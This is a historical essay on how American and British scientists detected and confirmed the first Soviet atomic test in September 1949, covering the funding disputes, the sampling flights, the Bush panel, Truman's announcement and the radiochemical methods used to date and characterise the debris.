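The Navy also tried to find out whether it had missed an earlier test. In July 1948 a young chemist, Jack Kane, sampled pond water on Shemya, in the Aleutians, and on Kodiak. He found no fission products, and Friedman and colleagues say this showed that no Soviet air burst had occurred for several years. That seems too strong, because Kane found no debris at either place even from the Sandstone tests, which had ended only about two months earlier. His samples therefore could not rule out an explosion elsewhere.

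### The fight over money

The Air Force had no budget for its detection work at Sandstone. Strauss arranged for the Atomic Energy Commission to lend it leftover Manhattan Project money, and other agencies advanced more. In August 1948 AFOAT-1 asked for a research and development programme that would commit $30 million in fiscal year 1949. The Research and Development Board, which could block military research spending, referred the request to its Committee on Atomic Energy, chaired by Oppenheimer.

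Oppenheimer's committee agreed to fund only debris sampling and studies of how to tell explosions from earthquakes. It argued that acoustic methods did not justify more effort because they had shown little promise at long range and gave more ambiguous results than radiochemistry. Oppenheimer's view had changed considerably since March, when he called the programme "nonsense" and thought it very unlikely that anyone could collect fission fragments a thousand miles away. The Sandstone results gave him good reason to change his mind about debris, and the short range of acoustic detection supported the committee's new objection.

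AFOAT-1 asked for a review by the board's geophysics committee, but the board backed Oppenheimer's committee. The programme's budget fell from $30 million to $12 million and then to $6 million, a fifth of the original request. In March 1949 Vandenberg, by then Air Force Chief of Staff, took the matter to the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They sent a memorandum, but the board found it too vague and appointed another panel to study the programme. Meanwhile the Committee on Atomic Energy maintained that the money would be better spent on other research.

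The argument for acoustic work was that debris could show that a bomb had exploded, but not exactly where. A review in 1951 found that radiochemistry could not locate a test and that acoustic methods needed further development for that purpose. Re-examination of the acoustic records of Joe-1 also revealed weak signals from two stations, which helped to fix the test's time and place. Oppenheimer's committee was right about the best way to detect the first test, but it was too quick to dismiss the value of a second method.

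The Navy also complained about costs. Friedman and colleagues compare their request for $80,000 to set up a Rainbarrel network with $32 million for AFOAT-1's filter flights. The $32 million is close to AFOAT-1's original request for its whole research programme, so it probably covered much more than flights. Gordin puts Rainbarrel at $150,000, just over a tenth of the cost of the Air Force's sampling operation, which implies less than $1.5 million for the flights. Rain collection was much cheaper on either comparison. The Air Force objected that the method depended on rain falling over one of the stations, whereas planes could search for the cloud.

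The official forecast made it harder to argue for building the network quickly. If a complete network took two years to build, the Air Force had to start by mid-1948 to be ready for the earliest possible date, mid-1950. To be ready for the most probable date, mid-1953, it could wait until mid-1951. Someone who planned around 1953 could reasonably hold back money in 1948 and 1949 while scientists improved the instruments. Oppenheimer's committee objected on technical grounds, so the forecast's influence on its decision is an inference. But Gordin writes that the Air Force put the interim network into operation largely to satisfy Strauss, when few officials expected a test soon.

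The Research and Development Board's new panel finished its study in September 1949, two weeks after Joe-1. It recommended a fiscal 1950 budget $1.7 million smaller than the amount AFOAT-1 had already committed. By 16 September the board had accepted the recommendation and ordered a halt to further spending on long-range detection. By then AFOAT-1's scientists were studying hundreds of radioactive filter papers, and the office persuaded the board's chairman, Karl Compton, to reverse the order.

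## From the first radioactive filter to Truman's announcement, September 1949

On Saturday, 3 September 1949, a WB-29 made a routine weather flight from Misawa in northern Japan to Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska. East of the Kamchatka Peninsula, its crew exposed a filter paper for three hours at 18,000 feet. Technicians at Eielson later measured 85 counts per minute on it, which was above the alarm threshold of 50 in force since 1 August but below the old threshold of 100. A second paper from the same plane gave 153.

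The report reached AFOAT-1's data analysis centre in Washington shortly after dinner, at the start of the Labor Day weekend, and became Alert 112. Hewlett and Duncan write in *Atomic Shield*, the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, that it required attention but did not justify alarm, since none of the earlier alerts had come from a bomb. The second filter paper was sent to Tracerlab in California, a three-day trip by ordinary flights, while the technicians in Alaska went on measuring the first.

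They wanted to see how fast its radioactivity faded. Even the longer-lived part of the natural radioactivity on a filter paper has a half-life of just under eleven hours, so it falls by about four fifths in a day. Fission products fade more slowly as they age, because the short-lived atoms decay first. As a rule of thumb, their total radioactivity is proportional to *t*^(−1.2), where *t* is the time since the explosion. Between the fifth day and the sixth it falls by only about a fifth, since (6/5)^(−1.2) is roughly 0.8.

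According to Northrup and Rock, as the staff in Washington plotted the readings from Alaska, it became increasingly clear that the air contained fresh fission products. But reactors make the same substances, so the staff could not tell from the readings whether a bomb had produced them.

A chart of the official forecast, left in the centre after Friday's briefing, put a Soviet test in 1951 at the earliest and most likely in 1953, with 1955 as a third date. It omitted the July estimate's mid-1950 date. Northrup and Rock recall that the staff, with these dates in front of them, thought the material could hardly be bomb debris.

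The analysts who studied the Bitterfeld calcium had faced a similar conflict in 1947 and had trusted the ore estimate over the new evidence. Unlike them, AFOAT-1's staff could collect more evidence within a day or two. They spent Sunday and Monday following the readings and sending out more planes.

### Finding the edges of the cloud

The staff first needed to know whether the plane had met the front of a radioactive cloud or its tail. If it was the front, most of the debris was still to the west; if the tail, the debris was already on its way to North America. They scheduled one flight from Alaska to Hawaii on Sunday and another from California to Alaska on Monday, to collect one line of samples to the west and one to the east. Later they sent a plane from Alaska to search over the Beaufort Sea, north of the American mainland.

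A much more radioactive filter paper came in on Monday evening, before the special flights had settled the question. Hewlett and Duncan put its count at twenty times that of the original paper, which would be about 1,700 counts per minute. Invention & Technology puts it at twenty times the alert level, or about 1,000. The first plane had probably flown through only a thin part of the cloud, whichever figure is right. By Tuesday the special flights and some ground stations were also reporting debris.

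At 3:30 a.m. on Wednesday, 7 September, the laboratory confirmed that the first samples contained fission products. This ruled out a natural cause, but not an accident at a Soviet reactor. The Air Force sent every available plane to collect more samples.

Between 3 and 16 September, the Air Weather Service flew 92 special sampling flights, covering an area from Guam to the North Pole and from California to the British Isles. The flights collected more than 500 radioactive samples, 167 of which measured over 1,000 counts per minute, at least twenty times the alarm threshold. An error with one filter or one contaminated plane could have caused the first alert, but it could not explain such high readings in about a third of the samples from so large an area.

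### The memorandum of 9 September

William Webster, who advised Defense Secretary Louis Johnson on atomic energy, began to think that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic device. Early on Thursday, 8 September, he called on Carroll Wilson, the general manager of the Atomic Energy Commission. Webster worried that more samples would not settle the matter. The proof would depend on a difficult interpretation of indirect evidence, and some people would find it hard to accept because the experts had expected the first Soviet test to come later. He proposed a panel of eminent scientists. He and Wilson agreed on Vannevar Bush as chairman because both the military and the commission were likely to accept his judgement.

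The next day Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the CIA director, sent President Truman a short warning. Hillenkoetter (1949), in *Report of Surveilance*, wrote that samples collected over the North Pacific between 3 and 7 September contained far more radioactive material than normal air. He said nobody had seen such concentrations since the tests at Eniwetok, which he misdated to August 1948. He listed four possible causes:

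- an atomic explosion on the continent of Asia;
- a volcanic eruption in Asia or in the islands north of Japan;
- gases from the Hanford plant, which low easterly winds might have carried out over the Pacific before higher westerly winds brought them back;
- waste from a Soviet atomic plant, or an explosion there.

Hillenkoetter gave the most detail about the volcano. According to intelligence reports, one had erupted in the northern Japanese islands on 2 September, and he thought it could very well have put radioactive material into the air. But the laboratory had found fission products two days before the date of his memorandum, and volcanoes do not produce them in measurable amounts. Either he had not seen the latest result or he was being very cautious. Of his four possible causes, only the first and last were serious possibilities, but he was right that nobody had yet confirmed an explosion.

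### Warning London

By Friday, 9 September, the radioactive air had crossed North America and was heading over the Atlantic towards Britain. Just before five o'clock that afternoon, Bush telephoned Wilson and asked him to call the Air Force at once. Within twenty minutes the heads of the detection programme were in Wilson's office. They wanted to ask the British to collect samples.

Wilson was uneasy because the Atomic Energy Act restricted the sharing of atomic information with other countries, and Congress had recently criticised the commission's technical exchanges with Britain. The British might miss the cloud if he waited even a day for legal advice, so, according to Hewlett and Duncan, he had no time to find out whether the exchange programme covered the request. At six he telephoned Alexander Longair, the British representative for technical cooperation in Washington. Northrup and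 Rock write that Truman gave his consent to the warning. The two accounts are compatible if someone else approached the president while Wilson was making his call, but Hewlett and Duncan do not mention such an approach.

Longair had just got home. He hurried to the Air Force office on G Street, and a staff car took him to the Pentagon. He spent most of the night there exchanging secret teletype messages with senior officials in London. Before he left in the early morning, he made sure that British planes would collect samples that day.

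Britain had its own routine sampling flights, but Burr notes that the next one was not due until 14 September. Special flights caught debris north of Scotland that the routine flight might have missed. The British samples came from the same cloud as the American ones, so they did not provide a different kind of evidence. But they made it much harder to blame the result on American equipment or on planes contaminated at Eniwetok.

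The US Navy's instruments also detected the debris. At Kodiak, the Naval Research Laboratory's gamma-ray detector gave strong signals when it rained between 6 and 12 September and again between 13 and 17 September. The laboratory's air monitor in Washington detected the debris on 10 September, and its staff collected the next rain there on 13 September. Friedman and colleagues recall that the Air Force also sent them a filter paper from a B-29. It gave only a few counts per minute, and they set it aside because their chemists were already working on far more radioactive material from the Kodiak rain.

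At Tracerlab, a small group worked around the clock for two weeks. Lloyd Zumwalt, who ran the laboratory, later said he had slept no more than four hours a day. Meanwhile Spofford English, a radiochemist on the Atomic Energy Commission's staff, arranged for the commission's laboratories to analyse samples independently. The Research and Development Board's order to stop further spending on detection arrived during this work, on about 16 September, and AFOAT-1 had to persuade the board's chairman to withdraw it.

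### Tracing the air back to Asia

AFOAT-1 still had to show where the debris had come from. The Signal Corps' acoustic records appeared to contain no sound wave from the explosion, and the Coast and Geodetic Survey's seismographs showed no shock from the Soviet Union. The analysts therefore had to use wind data to trace the debris back to its source.

The Weather Bureau traced the radioactive air backwards. A meteorologist starts from the place, height and time at which a plane collected a sample. He uses weather maps for the preceding hours to estimate the speed and direction of the wind there, then works out where the air was a few hours earlier. He repeats the step from the new position. Each step adds some error, especially over regions with few weather observations.

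An explosion anywhere along the resulting path could have produced the sample, provided that it happened just as the air was passing. The analysts therefore needed the chemists to date the explosion so that they knew how far back to trace the air. The debris covered the roughly 5,500 kilometres from Semipalatinsk to Kamchatka in about five days, at an average of about 45 kilometres an hour, so an error of one day in the date would move the estimated site by more than 1,000 kilometres.

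Several reports gave slightly different ranges for the date of the explosion. AFOAT-1's technical memorandum of 19 September gave 27 to 30 August. General Vandenberg, the Air Force Chief of Staff, gave 26 to 29 August, and the Weather Bureau's full report, not finished until 29 September, gave 27 to 29 August. The actual date, 29 August, falls within all three ranges.

The location was much less exact. Northrup and Rock report that the analysts placed the source over Asia between the 35th and 170th meridians east. This band runs from just west of Moscow to beyond Kamchatka, roughly 9,600 kilometres at the latitude of Semipalatinsk, and includes China and India. The analysts could attribute the explosion to the Soviet Union because they knew of no other country in the region that was anywhere near having a bomb. Two faint acoustic signals, which American analysts had missed at first, apparently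 helped them later fix the site to within 100 miles and the time to within ten minutes.

### The Bush panel

By Wednesday, 14 September, most of the people who had seen the evidence believed that the Soviet Union had tested a bomb, but Louis Johnson did not. When Webster told him that 95% of the experts accepted it, Johnson sided with the other 5%. His doubts delayed any announcement, even within the government.

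The delay worried the Atomic Energy Commission, which by law had to keep Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy "fully and currently informed". So many people already knew about the Soviet bomb, including the British, that a leak seemed unavoidable. At a meeting that afternoon, Commissioner Sumner Pike complained about the lack of progress towards an announcement. Webster and Wilson wanted firmer evidence first, and the commissioners present, Pike, Lewis Strauss and Gordon Dean, reluctantly agreed to wait.

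The panel met on Monday, 19 September, at the Air Force's detection headquarters on G Street. Its members were Bush, J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist Robert Bacher, who had recently left the Atomic Energy Commission, and Rear Admiral William Parsons, who had worked on the wartime bomb. Vandenberg and other senior officers attended, along with about a dozen scientists from the laboratories and a British delegation under William Penney, who led Britain's work on a bomb. After the two countries exchanged information about their detection systems, the panel questioned the scientists who had collected and analysed the samples.

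Hundreds of samples from across the northern hemisphere agreed in composition and age. If leaks had released the material over several days, the ages should have varied. The agreement and the distance the debris had spread pointed to a single large release of energy. The panel accepted Oppenheimer's draft, which called the findings "consistent with the view" that an atomic bomb had produced the fission products.

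That wording is weaker than a claim of proof, but the panel went further in the same report. It had considered other explanations and found none technically likely. According to Northrup and Rock, the panel argued that even the unlikely explanations that fitted the evidence required enough plutonium to make an atomic bomb. The panel therefore believed that a bomb had exploded. This was a good argument for a government deciding how to respond, because even if the Soviet Union had somehow blown up that much plutonium by accident, it would still have mastered the hardest part of making a bomb.

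The members were also hard to accuse of wanting this result, since Oppenheimer had called the detection programme nonsense eighteen months earlier and his committee had opposed much of its budget. Bush reported the verdict to Vandenberg in a letter dated 20 September, the same day as the ORE paper that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

### Truman's doubts

Shortly after three on the afternoon of the panel's meeting, Pike and Bacher went back to the Atomic Energy Commission. They and their colleagues concluded that only the chairman, David Lilienthal, could get a quick decision from Truman. Lilienthal was on holiday on Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts, so the commission sent General James McCormack by military plane to fetch him. McCormack was waiting when Lilienthal came home late that evening.

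On the flight to Washington early the next morning, McCormack could tell Lilienthal what had happened in the previous weeks. Lilienthal accepted the panel's conclusion because Bacher and Oppenheimer did. But James Webb, the Under Secretary of State, told him that an immediate announcement was out of the question. Britain had just devalued the pound, and Webb feared that the financial markets were too close to panic for more bad news. Bacher thought a leak was the greater danger, since about three hundred people now knew. He wanted the government to break the news itself rather than react to a rumour.

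Truman saw Lilienthal that afternoon. The president said he believed in giving people the facts, but he mentioned the devaluation, threatened strikes at home and crises all over the world. He also did not want to make things harder for the United Nations General Assembly, then meeting in New York, and he was still not certain that the Soviet Union had the bomb. He had already heard most of Lilienthal's arguments the evening before, from Johnson, General Omar Bradley and the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

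Truman's first set of reasons concerned timing and justified a delay of days or weeks at most. His doubt about the bomb is harder to explain after the panel's unanimous verdict. Hewlett and Duncan do not record his reasoning, but he may have been distinguishing between an experimental device and a weapon that a bomber could carry. The debris could not show which the Soviets had tested. Lilienthal left disappointed, and Oppenheimer was upset that the government was once again trying to conceal something that was no longer secret.

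Lynch (2019) writes in *How the U.S. Found Out About Russia's First Nuclear Test* that Truman received confirmation on Wednesday, 21 September, twelve days after Hillenkoetter's memorandum. That day he reviewed all the evidence with the Joint Chiefs. He then invited Senator Brien McMahon, chairman of the Joint Committee, and Bourke Hickenlooper, its senior Republican, to the White House. Hickenlooper was out of town, so McMahon came alone on Thursday. Truman showed him the panel's report and said he would announce the detection at Friday's Cabinet meeting.

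The reports from AFOAT-1 and the Bush panel, dated 19 and 20 September, are more likely to have influenced Truman's decision than Vandenberg's memorandum to Johnson, to which they were attached. Burr believes that the memorandum and the reports together shaped the decision, but dates the memorandum 22 September, a day after Truman had begun to prepare the announcement. Vandenberg wrote in it that he believed an atomic bomb had gone off over the Asiatic land mass, and that American, British and Navy scientists had confirmed the analysis.

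### The announcement

On the morning of Friday, 23 September, Truman told his Cabinet while Charles Ross, his press secretary, handed reporters a written statement. At the Capitol, Webster, Oppenheimer and others were with the Joint Committee members McMahon had been able to gather. Webster fended off questions about the detection system until the White House telephoned. The news alarmed the members, and a few talked vaguely of military reprisals. A thunderstorm was building outside, and at one loud clap someone exclaimed, "My God, that must be Number Two!", and the room laughed.

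Northrup and Rock give a more dramatic account of the timing. They describe a meeting that day with the official Stephen Early about the text and the hour of release. Some of those present wanted a few more days for the chemists to finish their analysis. Early took a telephone call, then told the meeting that a rumour of the Soviet test had reached the news wires and that the announcement had to go out immediately. There may well have been such a call, and it may have ended a last attempt at delay, but it cannot explain why Truman chose that day, because he had told McMahon his plan on Thursday.

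The danger of a leak nevertheless seems to have been the strongest reason for announcing. Three hundred Americans and an allied government knew, and the secret could not be kept until the markets, the unions and the General Assembly had calmed down. History News Network's *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test* (2019) gives another motive, that the White House wanted to speak before the Kremlin could boast of its success. In either case, Truman would have lost control of how the public heard the news. His public reason, which he put first in *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test* (1949), was that Americans were entitled to know about atomic developments as far as national security allowed.

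Truman announced evidence that "within recent weeks an atomic explosion occurred in the U.S.S.R." He gave no date and no hint of how the government knew. He wrote of an explosion, never a bomb, which Hewlett and Duncan think may reflect his remaining doubts. He had considered a shorter text earlier in the week, but he added a passage recalling that scientists had expected other nations to catch up, and renewed his call for international control of atomic energy.

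Truman wrote that the government had always taken the probability of a foreign bomb into account. Forecasts since 1944 show that it had expected one eventually, but the statement was misleading about the date, because his intelligence agencies still thought mid-1953 most probable. The reassurance appears to have worked with the press. By Monday most newspapers were reporting the news without sensation, and many quoted Bradley and Groves, who both said it was no cause for alarm.

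### Moscow's reply

The announcement probably stunned Stalin and the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling body. According to Burr, who draws on the historian David Holloway, they had not known that the United States had a system for detecting atomic tests. They had kept their test secret to avoid giving the Americans a reason to speed up the American weapons programme.

In its reply, the Soviet government did not admit that it had tested a weapon, and it tried to give the impression that it had had the bomb since 1947. This was false, since Reactor A did not start until June 1948. But the claim was useful, because foreign governments that believed it would assume the Soviet Union had had two years to build a stockpile, when it had only just exploded its first device.

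Washington kept the method of detection secret for years, although journalists soon guessed that the government had used "mechanical" means. Spies at the British Embassy told Moscow how the Americans had found the test, but knowing the method did not make an open-air explosion easier to hide. The Navy kept using its rain collectors through the next three Soviet tests, and the Soviet Union did not move its testing underground until after the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963.

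## What the debris showed and what it could not show

Truman could tell the public that an explosion had taken place "within recent weeks" because chemists had worked out the age of the debris. They had also concluded that the Soviet bomb had a plutonium core inside a shell of natural uranium, though Truman did not say so. They could not tell from the debris how many more bombs the Soviet Union had or how fast it could make them.

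### How two isotopes give a date

A filter paper catches an unknown share of a cloud, so the amount of barium-140 on it does not give the age of the debris. A large old sample and a small fresh one can produce the same count. Chemists instead compare two isotopes that decay at different rates. The ratio between them depends on its starting value and the time since the explosion, not on how much debris the paper caught.

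Each isotope has a decay constant, λ, equal to 0.693 divided by its half-life. After a time *t*, the fraction left is exp(−λ*t*). If *R* is the amount of a fast-decaying isotope divided by the amount of a slow-decaying one, then

*R*(*t*) = *R*(0) · exp(−(λ₁ − λ₂)*t*)

and the age of the sample is

*t* = ln(*R*(0)/*R*(*t*)) / (λ₁ − λ₂)

Barium-140, for example, has a half-life of 12.75 days, and cerium-144 has a half-life of 285 days. Their decay constants are 0.0544 and 0.0024 per day, a difference of about 0.052. After 14 days, the ratio of barium-140 to cerium-144 has fallen to exp(−0.727), or about 48% of its starting value. A chemist who finds 48% can therefore date the explosion to two weeks before the measurement. A 10% error in the measured ratio shifts the date by about 0.1/0.052, or two days.

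Other pairs give sharper or blunter dates:

| Isotope pair | Half-lives (days) | Ratio after 14 days, compared with the start | Shift in date from a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molybdenum-99 and cerium-144 | 2.75 and 285 | 3% | About 10 hours |
| Barium-140 and cerium-144 | 12.75 and 285 | 48% | About 2 days |
| Cerium-141 and cerium-144 | 32.5 and 285 | 77% | 5 to 6 days |

Molybdenum-99 gives the most precise date, but so little is left after two weeks that a chemist would struggle to measure it to within 10%. The two cerium isotopes give only a rough date, but because they are the same element, losing some cerium in the laboratory doesn't change the ratio between them.

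When chemists measure two different elements, they have to correct for such losses. To measure barium, for example, they add a weighed amount of ordinary barium to the dissolved filter paper, then separate out the barium and weigh it. If they recover 70% of the ordinary barium, they have also recovered 70% of the radioactive barium. They must then convert radiation counts into numbers of atoms. Tracerlab did this using material that Los Alamos had irradiated, as Northrup and Rock describe.

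The starting ratio is harder to determine than the decay rates. Barium-140 begins as xenon-140, a gas with a half-life of about 14 seconds, so some of it is still gas while other elements are already condensing into particles. A particle may therefore start with too little or too much barium. A 10% error in the starting ratio shifts the date by the same two days as a 10% error in the measurement, which is a good reason to use several pairs.

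AFOAT-1's range of 27 to 30 August is about as narrow as this method allows. Invention & Technology claims that Tracerlab put the explosion at midnight Greenwich time on 29 August and missed by only an hour. The barium-cerium ratio changes by about 0.2% in an hour, and nobody could measure the ratio that closely on a filter paper. Midnight may have been Tracerlab's central estimate, but if so, it was close to the true time largely by luck.

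### Telling an explosion from an accident

In a bomb, practically all the fissions happen within a millionth of a second, so every isotope pair should give the same date, apart from measurement errors. In a reactor, fission continues for weeks or months, so long-lived isotopes build up while short-lived ones decay almost as fast as they form. After a reactor has run steadily for a time *T*, the amount of an isotope in the fuel is proportional to (1 − exp(−λ*T*))/λ, where λ is the isotope's decay constant.

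Suppose a reactor runs for 100 days and then blows up. If chemists applied the dating formula to its fuel that day, they would get an age of about 12 days from molybdenum-99 and cerium-144, 30 days from barium-140 and cerium-144, and 40 days from the two cerium isotopes. They could tell from the disagreement that the fissions had not all happened at once.

Matching "radioactive birthdays", as Invention & Technology calls these dates, do not quite prove that a bomb exploded. A reactor with fresh fuel that ran out of control soon after it first started would also produce most of its fission products at nearly the same time. The Bush panel needed its separate argument about the quantity of plutonium to address such remote possibilities.

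The mixture of elements also helps to distinguish a bomb from a reactor accident. An overheated reactor releases mostly gases and elements that boil easily, such as iodine, and keeps most of its zirconium and cerium in the fuel, whereas a bomb vaporises everything. According to Northrup and Rock, the panel's report listed silver, zirconium and ruthenium among the fission products in the samples. Zirconium is particularly strong evidence of a bomb because it boils above 4,000°C.

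Invention & Technology also lists lead among the elements that Tracerlab separated. Fission makes practically no lead, but radon decays into radioactive lead. Separating it may have helped the chemists recognise natural radioactivity, though it could not have helped them date a bomb.

### The plutonium core

Plutonium and uranium-235 split into somewhat different mixtures of fragments. Plutonium-239 produces about ten times as much ruthenium-106 as uranium-235. A chemist can get a good idea of which material split by comparing the amount of ruthenium or silver with that of a common product like barium, even without finding any of the original fuel.

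AFOAT-1 had concluded by 19 September that the bomb contained plutonium. It must have relied on Tracerlab's work on the filter papers, since Northrup and Rock say the Navy separated plutonium from the Kodiak rain only after Truman's announcement. According to Invention & Technology, Tracerlab reached its conclusion because the debris contained plutonium itself.

According to Friedman and colleagues, the Naval Research Laboratory's material from the Kodiak rain gave tens of thousands of counts per minute for the main fission products. Luther Lockhart and Richard Baus, chemists at the laboratory, used it to prepare a plutonium sample that gave about 10 counts per minute of alpha particles, which plutonium emits as it decays. If the counter registered every decay, the sample contained about 180 billion plutonium atoms, weighing about 70 trillionths of a gram.

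Maurice Shapiro, a cosmic-ray physicist at the same laboratory, then placed the sample against thick photographic emulsion. An alpha particle leaves a track in the emulsion, and the more energy it has, the longer the track. The track lengths were consistent with plutonium, which supported the result of the chemical separation. Shapiro could not have distinguished plutonium-239 from plutonium-240 this way, because their alpha particles have almost the same energy.

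The proportions of the plutonium isotopes mattered because a wrecked reactor could also have scattered plutonium. After Los Alamos purified the Navy's sample, a plutonium chemist at the University of California found that its isotopes indicated an explosion rather than a reactor accident. Northrup and Rock do not give the proportions or the reasoning. One plausible clue is plutonium-238, which forms when a very fast neutron knocks another neutron out of plutonium-239. Such neutrons are much more common in a bomb than in a graphite reactor.

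The government kept the finding Top Secret for more than a dozen years, but it nearly came out within weeks. On 28 October 1949, Atomic Energy Commissioner Sumner Pike spoke at a Naval Research Laboratory banquet for a symposium on Geiger counters. With journalists present, he casually mentioned that Joe-1 had been a plutonium bomb. Friedman and colleagues describe the reaction of the few people there who knew the secret as "hearts in our throats", but nobody else seems to have noticed.

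### The uranium shell

The Nagasaki bomb had a heavy shell of natural uranium around its core, called a tamper. It held the core together slightly longer and reflected escaping neutrons back into it. If a Soviet bomb had a similar shell, neutrons would have changed some of its uranium-238 in two ways:

- A nucleus can capture a neutron and, as in a reactor, soon become neptunium-239, which has a half-life of 2.4 days.
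- A very fast neutron can instead knock two neutrons out of the nucleus while being absorbed itself. This leaves uranium-237, with a half-life of just under seven days.

Both products are much better evidence than uranium-238. Ordinary soil contains uranium-238, and a bomb on a tower draws soil into its fireball, so uranium-238 could appear alongside plutonium without a uranium shell, contrary to what Invention & Technology says. Nature makes almost no neptunium-239, so a measurable amount meant that neutrons had recently struck a lot of uranium.

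The chemists found neptunium-239 but had no standard to measure it accurately. It was decaying quickly, and by 12 September, two weeks after the test, less than 2% remained. At Tracerlab's urgent request, Los Alamos irradiated a sample over the weekend of 10 September and delivered it on the Monday. Northrup and Rock report that with this standard the analysts could firmly conclude that the Soviet device contained normal uranium.

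The neptunium could not show the shape of that uranium. The analysts inferred a shell because they knew how an implosion bomb worked and why its designers would include one. The inference was sound, but it relied on knowledge of their own bomb as well as on the Soviet debris.

Invention & Technology goes further and treats the similarity to the Nagasaki bomb as proof of massive Soviet espionage. The espionage was real, but the chemists could not have established it from the isotopes. A team working independently might have made the same choices, because plutonium's stray neutrons force a designer towards implosion and uranium is an obvious heavy metal for the shell.

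### Comparing the laboratories

Four groups examined material from Joe-1 in September:

| Group | Material | Age or date of the explosion | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracerlab, for AFOAT-1 | Air Force filter papers | 27–30 August, as AFOAT-1 reported it | Plutonium bomb with a uranium shell |
| Naval Research Laboratory | Rain and air at Kodiak and Washington | Probably not before 24 August | Recent atomic explosion; plutonium identified later |
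| Los Alamos | Material supplied by AFOAT-1 | Probably a month old or less | Mostly recent fission products |
| British laboratories | Air samples from British flights | No date in Burr's summary | Agreement that a bomb had exploded |

The Navy's report, by Peter King and Herbert Friedman, is dated 22 September, the day before Truman's announcement. It covers debris that the Kodiak and Washington stations detected between 9 and 20 September. The Los Alamos report, from Roderick Spence's group, is dated 4 October, but Invention & Technology says Los Alamos had already presented results to the Bush panel.

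Burr describes the Los Alamos analysis as independent, but Spence had earlier played a key part in improving Tracerlab's methods, and Los Alamos had supplied Tracerlab's calibration samples. If Spence's group had misjudged how much of some isotope a bomb produces, Tracerlab could have repeated the error. Agreement between the two laboratories was therefore good evidence against a careless measurement, but weaker evidence against a mistake in their shared data.

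The Navy's result was more independent. Its scientists had collected their own samples from rain, used their own chemists and built their own counters. Security rules also kept them unusually separate from AFOAT-1, since information flowed almost entirely from the Navy to the Air Force. A fault in the aircraft filters could not have affected the Kodiak tanks. The Navy's date was less exact but consistent with AFOAT-1's.

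British chemists also had their own samples, but an American warning had told them when to look, and their leader, William Penney, had been at Los Alamos during the war. All four groups sampled the same cloud and knew about the suspected test. They could still have disagreed about the test's date or nature, but none did.

Jack Healy, a radiation-safety scientist at the Hanford plutonium works, made a fifth detection by accident. He had put an air filter on nearby Rattlesnake Mountain to study how contamination changed with altitude. According to ACHRE, a federal committee that in the 1990s investigated radiation experiments, the readings were strange and faded so quickly that Healy concluded they came from a recent atomic test. Air Force specialists soon arrived to take his samples and data.

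Nobody had asked Healy to watch for a bomb, so expectation was less likely to have biased his reading. But Hanford released fission products of its own, which made it a poor place to detect those from elsewhere. The rapid fading of the radioactivity helped to distinguish the two sources, because Hanford usually left its fuel for 90 to 100 days before dissolving it, and by then the short-lived isotopes had decayed. ACHRE could not establish whether Healy's result reached Washington in time to support Truman's announcement.

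### Rereading the acoustic records

The chemistry gave a date but only a vague location. After the announcement, analysts found two weak acoustic signals, from which they placed the explosion at Semipalatinsk at 01:00 Greenwich time and estimated its yield at about 20 kilotons, equal to the energy of 20,000 tons of TNT. Invention & Technology puts the test at seven in the morning local time, which matches.

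A weak signal is easier to find when you know roughly when it should arrive. Low-pitched pressure waves travel through the atmosphere at about 300 metres a second, so a wave from Kazakhstan would take more than four hours to reach a station 5,000 kilometres away. The analysts could have used the chemists' date and the meteorologists' rough source area to decide which stretches of the recordings to concentrate on.

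For the result, Burr gives margins of error of 100 miles and ten minutes, which are consistent with each other because a pressure wave travels about 110 miles in ten minutes.

The yield estimate also came from the sound of the explosion. Invention & Technology says that analysts had a decent estimate from the quantity of debris and the weather, but Northrup and Rock write that without acoustic or seismic data they could not closely determine the yield. Their account is more believable, because calculating the yield from debris alone would require knowing what share of the cloud the filters had sampled, and the cloud was patchy and spread over much of the hemisphere.

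Chemists can measure a bomb's efficiency without knowing that share. If a sample contains the products of *f* fissions and *p* plutonium atoms that did not split, then

efficiency = *f* / (*f* + *p*)

The designers of an American test know how much plutonium they put in, so they can multiply it by the efficiency to find how much split, and hence the yield. Analysts of a Soviet test had to start with the yield and efficiency and work back to the amount of plutonium. A yield of 20 kilotons requires a little over a kilogram of plutonium to split. If the debris indicated an efficiency of 18%, for example, the core would have weighed about 6 kilograms. The actual calculation is more complicated, because some of the shell's uranium also splits and neutrons turn a little of it into new plutonium. But by combining the efficiency found from the debris with the yield found from the sound of the explosion,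 analysts could in principle estimate how much plutonium the Soviet Union had used in one bomb.

### How many bombs?

The debris of Joe-1 would have looked the same whether the Soviet Union had a second core ready or had used all its plutonium. The analysts therefore could not use the debris to check Moscow's false suggestion that it had possessed the bomb since 1947. They also could not have used debris to give a warning before the test.

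American planners still had to make assumptions about the stockpile. On 5 October, less than two weeks after Truman's announcement, an Air Force paper estimated how many atomic weapons the Soviet Union could produce. It also judged that Soviet Tu-4 bombers could already reach targets in the north-western United States and return. Burr writes that the estimate bore little relation to the actual situation. The Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953.

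Debris from later tests gave chemists more information about bomb design. In August 1953 the Soviet Union exploded Joe-4, a 400-kiloton device that drew part of its energy from fusion, in which light nuclei join together. Hans Bethe, Enrico Fermi and others at Los Alamos worked out from its debris that it had alternating layers of uranium and lithium deuteride, compressed by conventional explosives. The nuclear specialist Carey Sublette points out that the debris lacked the very heavy elements einsteinium and fermium, which the first American two-stage hydrogen bomb had produced in 1952. Their absence indicated that Soviet designers had not yet mastered the American method. But this kind of analysis covered only one device at a time, and to estimate a stockpile, analysts needed a way to measure plutonium production.

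### The Green Run

Between November 1948 and March 1949, the Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission tried to follow the radioactive gases from American plutonium plants by plane. They made twenty flights at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and three at Hanford. According to *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, they could follow the gases for at most 17 miles at Oak Ridge and less than 2 miles at Hanford, where scrubbers washed much of the radioactivity out of the exhaust.

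After Joe-1, the Air Force wanted a stronger source. On 25 October 1949 it agreed on a plan with the commission and General Electric, which ran Hanford. On the night of 2–3 December, workers there dissolved fuel that had cooled for only 16 days, with the scrubbers turned off. The experiment was named the Green Run because fuel cooled so briefly was called "green".

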